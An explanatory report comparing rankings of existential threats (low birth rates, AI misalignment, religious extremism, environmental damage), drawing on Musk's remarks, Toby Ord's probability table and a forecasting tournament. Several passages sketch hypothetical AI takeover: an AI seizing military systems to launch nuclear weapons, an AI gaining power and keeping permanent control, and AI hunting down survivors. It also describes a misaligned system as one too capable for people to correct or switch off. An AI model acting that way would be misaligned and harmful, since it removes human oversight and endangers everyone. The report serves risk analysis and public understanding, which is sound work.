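# Ranking the threats to human civilisation: low birth rates, AI misalignment, religious extremism and environmental damage

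## The threats on the list and what makes a threat existential

An existential threat is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Philosophers, forecasters, governments and pollsters have ranked such dangers, and their rankings disagree. One much-reported list dates from March 2022, when Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the German media company Axel Springer, asked Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, for his biggest fear. Musk named three, according to *Elon Musk reveals the three things that he think could end humanity* (Herbert, 2022): the birth rate, which he said "might be the single biggest threat to the future of human civilization", "artificial intelligence going wrong" and "religious extremism".

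### Musk's reasons, and how his list has moved

Musk told Döpfner that most of the world wrongly believes there are too many people, that births are falling fast, and that the United Nations' population estimates make no sense to him. *Elon Musk believes ‘civilization will crumble’ if people don’t have more babies* (Hou, 2021) quotes an earlier post, from July 2021, in which he called population collapse potentially the greatest risk to civilisation's future. That December he said at a Wall Street Journal event that civilisation would crumble unless people had more children.

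Musk is rather vague about how civilisation would crumble. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Declining Birth Rates Could Threaten Entire Civilisations* (2026) traces his worry partly to shrinking workforces, with fewer taxpayers supporting more retirees and a strain on health care and pensions. These are serious fiscal problems, but they fall far short of ending civilisation. In the Döpfner interview, Musk described a second mechanism, though he was discussing longer lifespans, not birth rates. He argued that people seldom change their minds, so a society whose old people do not die gets stuck with old ideas. The same argument applies to a country with few births, because its population is also old.

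Musk worries about AI because of the gap in intelligence. Garnett (2022), in *Elon Musk Explains The Top 3 Threats To Humanity*, cited a 2017 remark in which Musk compared the future gap between AI and people to that between a person and a cat, or more. Musk did not tell Döpfner why he worries about religious extremism, but Garnett cited an earlier, undated remark in which he said that growing extremism threatens the advancement of science, and that how much this matters depends "on how far that goes". His concern there is stagnation, not the terrorism and holy war that most people would think of first.

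Musk deliberately left climate change off the list. He told Döpfner that humanity will solve it and that the only question is when. *Elon Musk might have it backwards* (Berger, 2022) quotes an August 2022 post in which he called population collapse from low birth rates "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming". He added that he still considered warming a major risk.

Musk has not always ranked the birth rate first. In March 2017, Clancy (2017) noted in *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence* that Musk had once called AI the "biggest existential threat" to humankind. Musk also used the word "existential" in an interview summarised in Axios' *Elon Musk*, where he called it insane that people paid so little attention to whether AI would destroy humanity. He kept warning about AI after he moved birth rates to the top. At a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he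 said AI was "most likely going to be great" but put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10% to 20% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). He was raising billions for his own AI company, xAI, at the time. None of his statements about population collapse includes a comparable figure.

In 2026 Musk's warnings shifted between AI and low birth rates within weeks. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), recorded in July, the interviewer asked whether he still saw a 10% to 20% chance that robots would end humanity. Musk did not repeat the figure. He said the risk was "not zero" but that he had decided to look on the bright side, since he could not stop AI even if he wanted to. On 24 August he wrote "Humans are disappearing", and on 5 September "Humanity is dying out", both quoted in Semana's *Elon Musk desata preocupación con advertencia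 que lanzó tras un cambio* (2026). About a week later, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced systems, Musk posted that Amodei was right. He then said he agreed that AI carries major risks but not with the full plan for slowing down, according to the Shanghai outlet 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in mid-September, he said the risk would grow unless developers did more about safety. Asked what a disaster might look like, he described an AI that takes control of military systems and orders a nuclear launch, as the Turkish daily Cumhuriyet (2026) reported. By 26 October he was writing about fertility again, and a month later he wrote about ancient Rome.

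Much of this movement probably reflects what prompted each remark. Musk's population posts of autumn 2026 mostly respond to someone else's post or statistic about births, and his AI remarks mostly answer interviewers' questions about AI. Only Döpfner asked him to compare threats, and even then he hedged with "might be". The list therefore records strong and repeated worries, but it is weak evidence that he ranks them in a settled order.

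### What would have to happen

People often use "existential" loosely in interviews. Researchers separate several outcomes that everyday speech does not distinguish, and they have another term for things that cause harm through other threats.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No human beings remain | An asteroid strike whose after-effects nobody survives |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a loss of humanity's long-term prospects from which it cannot recover | A worldwide tyranny that no one can ever overthrow |
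| Global catastrophe | A disaster that kills a large share of humanity but may allow recovery | A pandemic that kills one person in ten within five years |
| Civilisational collapse | The loss of large-scale states, industry and science across the world, with people surviving | Survivors of a nuclear war who farm by hand, without power grids or national governments |
| Risk factor | Something that does not end humanity itself but makes other threats more likely or more deadly | Repeated crop failures that push two nuclear-armed neighbours towards war |

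A catastrophe is existential if its damage is permanent, and the number of deaths is a poor guide to that. Forecasting studies often define a global catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people. Such an event is not existential if the survivors rebuild, even if that takes a thousand years. The unbreakable tyranny in the table would be existential even if it killed no one. Collapse is existential only if the survivors never recover industry and science.

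Musk's three fears rank very differently on this scale. An AI seizing a nuclear arsenal, as he fears, would cause at least a global catastrophe. Extremism that holds back science is existential only if it does so everywhere and permanently; if it does so in one region or for one century, it is a setback. Low birth rates are unusual because they cause no additional deaths. They could in principle lead to extinction if every generation for many centuries failed to replace itself. A weaker claim is that they could be a risk factor, by leaving a smaller and older population less able to cope with another threat. These two claims need very different evidence, and people who call population decline an existential threat do not always say which they mean.

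### Whose civilisation

The word "civilisation" is similarly loose. It can mean the human species, the industrial society that supplies most people with food and energy, or one nation or culture among many. Musk uses it in all three senses.

"Humanity is dying out" is a claim about the species. Taken literally, it is false now and will remain so for some decades if official projections hold. The post responded to a US Census Bureau finding that people aged 65 and over now outnumber the world's youngest children, but OK!'s *'Humanity Is Dying Out'* (2026) points out that the bureau also projects growth from about 8.1 billion people in 2025 to 10.2 billion in 2060. In August 2022, by contrast, Musk said that civilisation would crumble without oil and gas in the short term, a remark that Berger set beside Musk's post on population. He can only have meant industrial society, since humans lived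 without oil wells for most of their history.

Musk's warnings are often about a single country. After the US fertility rate hit a record low, he warned that "America is trending towards extinction", according to Fortune (2024). In his post of 26 October 2026 about Italy and Japan, where women had about 1.14 children each in 2025, he wrote that "entire countries and cultures will go extinct forever". In late November he said Hong Kong would be "gone soon" unless its birth rate changed. He added that births collapse whenever a civilisation enjoys long prosperity and faces no serious external threat, and gave Rome after the destruction of Carthage as an example. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Claims Prosperity—Not Poverty—Collapses Birth Rates* (2026) notes that he offered no Roman birth figures and no evidence of cause.

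The sense matters because evidence for one of these claims may be no evidence for another. Italy recorded 355,772 births in 2025, 3.8% fewer than the year before, but its population stayed roughly stable because immigrants made up for much of the shortfall. That doesn't show whether Italian culture will survive if immigration keeps making up for low births, which may well be Musk's concern. When asked in July why he intervenes in European politics from abroad, he said that he thinks of "the West collectively". The survival of the species hardly depends on cultural continuity, and migration cannot help there because it doesn't add to the world's population.

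Musk could fairly reply that if every country follows Italy, the national extinctions add up to a global one. The trend gives this some support, since over 71% of the world's people lived in countries at or below replacement fertility in 2023, up from 45% a decade earlier. But human extinction requires much stronger assumptions than the disappearance of one nation, because the remaining countries would have to join them and no population anywhere could recover in the time extinction would take.

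### Four choices behind any ranking

Ranking threats requires deciding which outcome counts, what period to consider, whether to include indirect effects, and whether to rank them by likelihood or by where effort would do the most good. Musk's list does not specify any of these.

An estimate of existential risk is clear only if it specifies both the outcome and the period. Musk gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", without saying how bad or by when. The Economist's interviewer, citing a podcast from 2025, applied the same range to robots wiping out humanity, which is a far narrower event. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next ten years above 10%, 澎湃新闻 reported in its account of the September debate. Some may think his number much too high, but his claim is clear. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates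 many later rankings take as a starting point, also defined his terms in advance, estimating the risk of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

Changing the period a ranking covers can be enough to reverse its order. The Census Bureau projects that the world will still have more people in 2060 than it has now, so a ranking that stops there can give extinction through low fertility a probability of almost zero. Over a thousand years, such an extinction becomes at least arguable, but estimating its probability also means guessing how technology and custom will change in that time. By contrast, Musk told The Economist that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years, which by his account would put the danger well within the lifetime of most people now living.

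Harm is hard to assign to a single threat when one threat contributes to another. Berger argued that Musk may have cause and effect the wrong way round, because fear of climate change is putting people off having children. She cited a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in which about 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have any. Some of them may still have children later, so the survey does not show how many births the fear has prevented. If the effect is large, part of the harm from low birth rates should be attributed to climate change, and a ranking that included it under both headings would count it twice. Musk's own example of AI launching a nuclear weapon could likewise go under AI, as the cause, or under nuclear war, as the means.

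One threat can also make another less serious. In the July interview Musk predicted that within ten years robots and AI would supply more goods and services than people could consume. If he is right, a shortage of workers to support the retired would no longer matter, which would remove one of the main reasons to fear a low birth rate. His prediction is consistent with his forecast about population decline only if that decline threatens something machines cannot provide.

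Two people who agree on every probability may still rank the threats differently if one sorts by likelihood and the other by what an extra year of work could achieve. Musk seems to do some of each. He grants that warming is a major risk but ranks it low partly because he expects humanity to deal with it. He emphasises the birth rate partly because he thinks nearly everyone else has the facts backwards. That would mean the problem is neglected, which affects where to put effort but not how likely the threat is. He says nobody can stop AI, which would count against spending effort there, yet he also recommends that competing developers test one another's models for a week or two before release, which he considers easy to arrange.

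### Four threats and two rivals

Low birth rates shrink a population once women have fewer than about 2.1 children on average, the number that keeps each generation as large as the last. The fear is that a shrinking humanity will lose the means to sustain an advanced society or eventually die out. AI misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and it threatens everyone if the system is too capable for people to correct or switch off. Religious extremism is doctrine held so absolutely that its followers will use violence or coercion to impose or fulfil it, whether through weapons of mass destruction or through a regime that suppresses dissent and inquiry. Environmental damage, which Musk left off his list, covers climate change and the loss of the soils, waters and living systems that large societies depend on for food.

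Published rankings usually also include engineered pandemics and nuclear war, often near the top. An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a pathogen that somebody has built or altered to spread more easily or kill more people. Neither danger was among the three fears Musk gave Döpfner, but in July 2026 he told The Economist that a massive global pandemic or a third world war could still derail the age of abundance he expects. He did not mention the birth rate in that answer.

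## A philosopher's table of probabilities

Musk has given a probability only for AI. In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave one for each of eleven dangers and one for all of them combined. Each figure is his own estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from those dangers within the next hundred years. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of such estimates, transcribed the rows of Ord's table.

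| Danger | Chance in the next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
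| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned (misaligned) AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| All human-made risks | 1 in 6 | 17% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 17% |

Ord tried to keep these judgements apart from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, as he explained in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). For supervolcanoes, the scientific figure is about a 1 in 200 chance per century of an eruption that pours out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock. Humanity could survive such an eruption, as it did about 74,000 years ago, and Ord puts the existential risk at only 1 in 10,000.

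He also dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its prospects, even if the deaths come centuries later. A slow danger therefore counts within the hundred years only if humanity passes a point of no return in that time.

### What 2,000 centuries of survival rule out

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had carried a 1% chance of ending the species in each of them, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about one in 500 million. At a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, the chance would be about 37%, so our survival would not be surprising. Ord concludes that natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century. The argument also covers undiscovered natural dangers, provided they have not grown worse over time.

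The longer survival record of the whole genus *Homo* gives a tighter limit. Aird reports that Ord and two colleagues used it in 2019 to calculate that the yearly risk is probably below one in a million. Over a century, that limit comes to 1 in 10,000, which is Ord's figure for all natural risks.

Wiblin objected that only survivors can look back, so any species that does will find a record of survival, however dangerous its world. Ord replied that the length of the record is still evidence, because in a dangerous universe most observers would find themselves much earlier in their species' history. Koehler pointed out that a much younger species might not yet be clever enough to ask the question. Ord granted that this complicates his argument, and that some theories of how to reason from one's own existence would create problems for it.

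Human-made dangers have no such record. Ord infers only that there is no similar evidence that they are small, not that they are large. He lists even naturally arising pandemics among the human-made dangers in his table, because modern travel and trade have changed how far a disease can spread.

### Figures that rest on judgement

Ord reached his 10% estimate for AI by multiplying two guesses. He gave a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, which matched surveys of AI researchers and the public at the time. If they do, he gave a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. The 20% rests largely on an analogy with other animals, which humans dominate through their mental abilities, so something with greater abilities could displace humans. Ord added that the people trying to align AI with human values were finding the work extremely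 hard. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a critic who put the risk at 2% would not be far from his view. He also counts a future in which people survive under a machine's control as an existential catastrophe, so the 10% is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

He reached his nuclear figure of 0.1% in the same way, by multiplying his estimates of the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century (5%) and the chance that such a war would permanently end humanity's potential (2%).

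Ord rates engineered pandemics as more than 300 times as risky as natural ones because somebody may be trying to kill as many people as possible. Evolution favours germs that spread, and wiping out their hosts does not help them spread. He gives unforeseen risks the same 1 in 30, because people 50 or 100 years ago could hardly have predicted what he now considers the greatest dangers. He admitted in the interview that he had less of a defence for not setting that figure higher. Most of his climate figure likewise allows for mechanisms that nobody has identified. He gave nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, as a precedent. Scientists did not think of it until the early 1980s, almost four decades after the first nuclear weapons.

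### Working the sum

Adding the rows gives 19%. That slightly overstates the total, because humanity can lose its future only once. If the dangers are independent, the right method is to multiply the chances of surviving each one:

0.9 (AI) × 0.967 (engineered pandemics) × 0.967 (unforeseen risks) × 0.98 (other human-made risks) × 0.997 (nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage) ≈ 0.82

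The remaining rows are too small to show, so the total risk is about 18%, close to Ord's 1 in 6. Without AI it would be just under 9%, so AI accounts for more than half. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and all other natural dangers together come to about 0.3%.

In the table's caption, which Aird quotes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord warned that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Tripling the climate change estimate adds less than a quarter of a percentage point to the total risk, whereas varying the AI estimate from a third to three times its value moves the total from about 12% to about 36%. AI and engineered pandemics could also swap ranks, but climate change could not overtake either of them, because three times its risk is 0.3%, while a third of the engineered-pandemic risk is 1.1%.

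These figures all assume that people will act to reduce the risks. Ord put the risk at about 1 in 3 if people carry on as they are, then halved it because he expects them to respond, especially once near misses with AI or biotechnology become impossible to ignore. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably remove. Musk similarly left climate change off his list because he expects humanity to solve it. A low place in a ranking can therefore mean that a danger is small, or that the person ranking it trusts others to deal with it.

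### Threats without a row

Ord's table has no separate row for low birth rates or religious extremism. It does include overpopulation, the opposite concern to low birth rates, under "other environmental damage", which also covers the exhaustion of critical resources and the loss of biodiversity.

Other rows partly cover religious extremism. Ord mentioned cults that want to kill everyone among the people who might engineer a pandemic, so some of that 1 in 30 may already include religious violence. A permanent worldwide theocracy would be a case of lock-in and would come under "other human-made risks". According to Aird's commentary, Ord grouped dystopian scenarios there with nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. He gave the whole group 1 in 50, so there is no separate figure for tyranny, religious or otherwise. Unforeseen risks could in principle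 include an unexpected consequence of religious extremism or falling fertility, though falling fertility itself is already foreseen.

A threat can also add to existential risk indirectly, as a risk factor, which Ord measures by how much the total risk would fall if the factor disappeared. His main example is war between great powers, which he thinks accounts for about a tenth of all existential risk, or 1.7 percentage points. That is seventeen times his figure for the direct risk from nuclear war. He argues that without the threat of a great-power war, countries would build fewer weapons and cooperate better against every other danger. By the same test he gave climate change between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, because it strains international relations and uses up effort that could go elsewhere. These amounts overlap with the table's rows and with one another, so they cannot simply be added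 to the total.

Ord, Wiblin and Koehler discussed stagnation while considering a world whose population had shrunk because of extreme warming. Wiblin suggested that if no more than a billion people could live at once, there might be too few researchers and factories for technology to advance. Ord doubted this, because the world kept developing when it had a billion people, and a future billion would still have today's knowledge. He accepted that the argument holds for a small enough population, since ten people could not go to space. Koehler thought a smaller humanity might still lose some of its potential, and Ord replied that losing half of it would be half as bad as an existential catastrophe.

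Permanent stagnation therefore matters on Ord's scale even if it kills no one. People who worry about birth rates could use this to argue that low fertility belongs on the scale too. However, Wiblin imagined a population capped at a billion, whereas one with fertility below replacement has no cap and can keep shrinking. Ord's comparison with the past is reassuring only if that decline eventually stops.

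A risk factor adds much to the total risk only if it makes the largest dangers worse. If the risks from AI and engineered pandemics were each a tenth higher for an older and smaller humanity, the total would rise by about 1.2 percentage points. That is four times Ord's combined estimate of the direct risks from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. If depopulation made only volcanoes more dangerous, the effect would be too small to notice. Ord calls the idea of risk factors dangerous because people can use it to justify working on almost anything they already care about.

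### Which risks rose and which fell

In *The Precipice Revisited*, nearly four years after the book appeared, Ord reassessed four of the risks. He judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while for pandemics and AI some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the originals, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none had moved that far.

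The estimated risk from climate change fell for two reasons. Emissions were heading well below the worst pathway that scientists had modelled, partly because people had acted to reduce them. Scientists had also narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given amount of carbon dioxide, which made the extreme cases look less likely. This second change showed that the danger had always been smaller than Ord feared, not that the world had become safer.

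Nuclear risk rose because of changes since the book, in which Ord had called a great-power war in the 2020s almost unthinkable. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding that work. Ord had given nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage the same figure in 2020, so his review puts nuclear war above climate change.

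On pandemics, Ord was encouraged that several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected at least two. He was also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and about genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown pathogen. But governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and language models were making dangerous biology easier to learn. Ord has not been quite consistent about the danger of research that makes pathogens deadlier in order to study them. In 2020 he told Wiblin and colleagues that little of the risk came from it, but in 2024 he listed it among the sources of extreme pandemics that had worried him most when he wrote the book.

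AI shifted from systems that learn to win games to systems that learn from human writing. Ord's original scenario involved an agent, meaning a system that acts to achieve a goal. Language models are not inherently agents, and they learn a great deal about human values from their training text, although they may not act on it. He expected that people could turn them into agents, and developers have since done so widely, which makes this part of his review less reassuring than it was in 2024. He welcomed governments' new interest in AI safety, but feared that competition between the largest technology companies would make them take more risks.

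### The case against the figures

Ord told Wiblin and Koehler that reading the book would not compel anyone to accept his numbers. He published them because it seemed almost irresponsible to him to call a risk "serious" without saying how large it is. That is a fair reason to give numbers, but critics still have little working to check.

In a direct response to Ord in 2020, James Fodor tried to supply the missing steps. He put the existential risk from misaligned AI at 0.05%, two hundred times lower than Ord's estimate. Both men start with a 50% chance that AI surpasses humans this century. In Fodor's estimate, the AI must then gain the power to take over, have a reason to do so, and either kill everyone or keep permanent control. He gave each of these three steps a 10% chance, for a combined chance of one in a thousand. Ord gave a single figure of 20% for everything after the first step.

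Fodor had substantial reasons for his low numbers. He argued that taking power requires loyalty and cooperation as well as intelligence, and that an AI need not single-mindedly maximise anything. But dividing a scenario into more steps tends to lower the product of their probabilities, particularly if other scenarios lead to the same outcome. The AI researcher Rohin Shah put his own numbers on Fodor's steps and got about 1%. When he allowed for many AI systems acting together, instead of one dominating all the others, he got about 8%, close to Ord's figure. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how an AI takeover would happen, and Shah's version of that seems more complete.

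For engineered pandemics, Fodor arrived at 0.0002%, more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's estimate. He thought there was only a 1% chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible. The deadliest disease he knew of that spreads readily between people, a form of Ebola, kills about 90% of those who catch it, while extinction would require the deaths of more than 99.9999% of humanity. Anyone plotting this would also need to make the pathogen without being able to test it widely, and every major government and all of medicine would have to fail. Aird reports that Will Bradshaw, another commentator, disputed some of Fodor's inputs. Fodor also counted only extinction, while Ord included a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Such a collapse would have to be far more likely than extinction to explain such a large gap, and Fodor's objection about lethality is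 strong. Covid partly supports both views, because the vaccines came quickly, as Fodor would expect, but many governments coped badly.

Putting both of Fodor's figures into Ord's table lowers the total to about 5.6%. Almost all of that comes from the unforeseen and "other" risks, which have the least evidence behind them. Fodor said that his estimates "should not be taken very seriously".

The philosopher Will MacAskill, who put the existential risk this century at about 1%, challenged the total on different grounds. He argued that if humanity might last a million centuries, the chance that this one is the most important looks tiny before one considers any evidence, and the available evidence may be too weak to raise it much. Ord answered that the probability should not be spread evenly over the future, because extinction can happen only once and an early catastrophe rules out all later ones.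 He also noted that about 5% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which suggests a starting figure nearer 1 in 20 than 1 in a million. They disagree largely about what probability to start from when evidence is thin. Ord rejects the view that a danger is almost impossible until somebody proves otherwise, but he accepts that there must be some positive reason to worry, as he thinks there is with AI.

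Ord's numbers may influence even readers who reject his reasoning. Aird warns in his commentary that people could anchor on them, letting a figure they have seen pull their own estimate towards it. He thought a margin of a factor of three was far too confident for this subject, yet admitted that knowing Ord's views moved his own considerably. One reader replied that the margin follows from rounding to the nearest power of ten, which allows an error of a factor of about 3.2 either way. Rounding explains the size of the margin, but does not show that Ord has the right power of ten.

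Agreement between experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many who publish such estimates know one another and have seen one another's figures. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano also gave a figure of about 10% for AI, but he was estimating how much of the future's expected value humanity loses through the risk of failing to align AI, not the probability of a catastrophe. He told his interviewer, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

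## How forecasters and specialists rank the threats

Ord's table reflects only his own judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, collected estimates from 169 people and had them debate each other in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Of the participants, 89 were superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate predictions about events up to roughly two years ahead. The other 80 were experts, some on a single danger such as AI or nuclear weapons and some on existential risk in general.

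### Four months of argument

Participants first gave their probabilities individually. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put them into online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Next, they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined teams debated the questions and forecast again. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and participants gave their final forecasts in a fourth stage.

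Forecasting tournaments normally reward the most accurate forecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works badly for existential risk, because the answers come slowly and few short-run events are a good guide to them. A correct forecast of extinction could also never be rewarded, because nobody would survive. For dates after 2030 the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the closest predictions scored highest. The hope is that predicting what careful people will conclude takes much the same thought as working out the answer. The institute also gave prizes for good written explanations.

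Superforecasters did better than experts at predicting other participants' forecasts, a test called reciprocal scoring. But Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that their lead came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their higher scores may partly reflect how well they know one another.

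High scorers among both the superforecasters and the AI specialists gave lower risks than their groups as a whole. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI specialists, only five people, put it at 0.24%.

### Nuclear war first, or AI first

In the tournament, a global catastrophe had its usual meaning, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant world population falling below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecast.

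| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still spare remote islands, the Arctic tundra and much of the southern hemisphere. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara alone. In his Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggests that participants rated AI highest for extinction because it could hunt down survivors.

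Specialists rank AI first for both catastrophe and extinction. The table does not show that the AI figures come from about 30 AI specialists and the nuclear figures from 13 nuclear specialists, so no single group produced this ranking. Specialists may exaggerate the danger they have chosen to study. The nuclear specialists seem not to have done so for catastrophe, because 45 experts from other fields also gave a median of 8%. Those experts gave a lower estimate than the specialists for nuclear extinction, at 0.19%.

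Nuclear specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of a nuclear catastrophe differed by a factor of two, but their estimates for extinction differed by a factor of more than seven. The institute suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about whether a nuclear war would happen. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. No one has tested the models of nuclear winter, and some forecasters suspected that campaigners for disarmament had produced the most frightening ones.

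Forecasters also disagreed about how to estimate the chance of nuclear war from past experience. Most took the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, since the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others started from one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Those with higher forecasts tended to give more weight to the near misses of the Cold War, though what counts as a near miss, and how near it was, is a matter of judgement. One team found that the choice of starting rate alone could change the estimate tenfold or more.

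Superforecasters put the other dangers lower. In a survey after the tournament, they gave pathogens a 1.8% chance of causing a global catastrophe, with slightly more than half of that from natural outbreaks, and a 0.012% chance of causing extinction. They gave natural disasters a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.0043% chance of causing extinction. Ord, however, rated engineered pandemics far above nuclear war. The superforecasters' extinction estimates for separate causes add up to less than 0.5%, about half of the 1% they gave for all causes together. Medians need not add up, but the gap suggests that these forecasters either allowed for causes the organisers had not listed or were not very consistent about such small numbers.

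The order also varies among forecasters in the same group. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares the most optimistic forecasters who did not answer zero. Their estimates of the yearly risk of extinction are about seven times higher for nuclear weapons than for AI, whereas the median estimate is higher for AI.

Despite all this, the two groups largely agreed about where extra effort should go. When the institute asked how they would divide another $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. When asked after the tournament how to spend $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Hadshar's explanation is that they thought AI was currently underfunded, even if it deserved less than nuclear risk overall. Someone can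 therefore want the next researcher to work on AI while believing that nuclear war is the more likely disaster.

### Threats the questions left out

Low birth rates do not appear in these results because the definitions count deaths, and low birth rates add none. Even if the definitions also counted a fall in population from fewer births, little would change, because a world population shrinking by 1% a year would take more than ten years to fall by a tenth.

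Low birth rates are even further from meeting the threshold for extinction, a population below 5,000. If the population had begun to shrink by 1% a year in 2022, about 3.7 billion people would remain in 2100, and it would take about 1,400 years in total to fall below 5,000. Even if births had stopped everywhere on the day the tournament closed, far more than 5,000 people would still be alive in 2100, the youngest of them aged 78.

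The tournament is therefore not evidence that superforecasters or experts consider depopulation harmless. Forecasters could have counted it indirectly, as a risk factor for nuclear war or for losing control of AI, but it is not among the main arguments that Hadshar and the institute collected from the teams on those two subjects. That is hardly surprising, since the deadline was 2100 and few of the experts would have had reason to study birth rates.

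Religious extremism was not listed separately either, although the nuclear questions covered terrorists as well as states. Some forecasters ruled out terrorism as a cause of nuclear catastrophe because they did not believe terrorists could acquire hundreds of weapons. The institute also asked who would first use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear power or its ally by 2030. Superforecasters gave a probability of 0.02% for all non-state groups together, 0.2% for Pakistan and 1% for Russia. A religious regime that controlled a state's arsenal would count under that state, so the figure for non-state groups covers only part of the danger from religious extremism.

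Climate change received plenty of attention, but the questions were about matters such as future temperatures and the cost of clean technology rather than mass death. The institute's comparison of causes has no entry for human-caused warming. Of the four threats in this report, only AI has a figure.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The debate barely brought the two groups closer, though the organisers had expected it to. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the first full account of the tournament, called this the most puzzling result, because participants had spent months in discussion, written millions of words and could earn money for persuading others.

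Two years later, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had not moved towards one another because they looked for support for what they already believed instead of weighing the evidence methodically. People are especially prone to this, they argued, when decades will pass before anyone can show that they were wrong. As evidence, they noted that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

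The pattern in their forecasts could also arise without bias. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2050s should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The mistake about other people's views is harder to excuse, because participants had spent months reading those views.

Participants describe more mundane problems. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was among the more worried about AI, wrote that the 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. He would have preferred to focus on a few disputed points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human ability to far beyond it. By his account, many of his fellow superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and in 2022 he could not get them to look closely. Others, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled hastily written notes,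 teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and waits of more than a week for a reply, by which time one of them had forgotten what he had argued.

The results probably also depended on who took part and who stayed. Readers of the announcement noted from the full paper that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members treat existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 6% therefore comes from a group that leaned towards people already worried about extinction. McCluskey also doubted the experts' technical knowledge. He met nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the specialists he debated.

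Other things being equal, those facts are a reason to lower the experts' figures, but not to adopt the superforecasters' figures, because no one has shown that skill at predicting the next two years carries over to predicting the next eighty.

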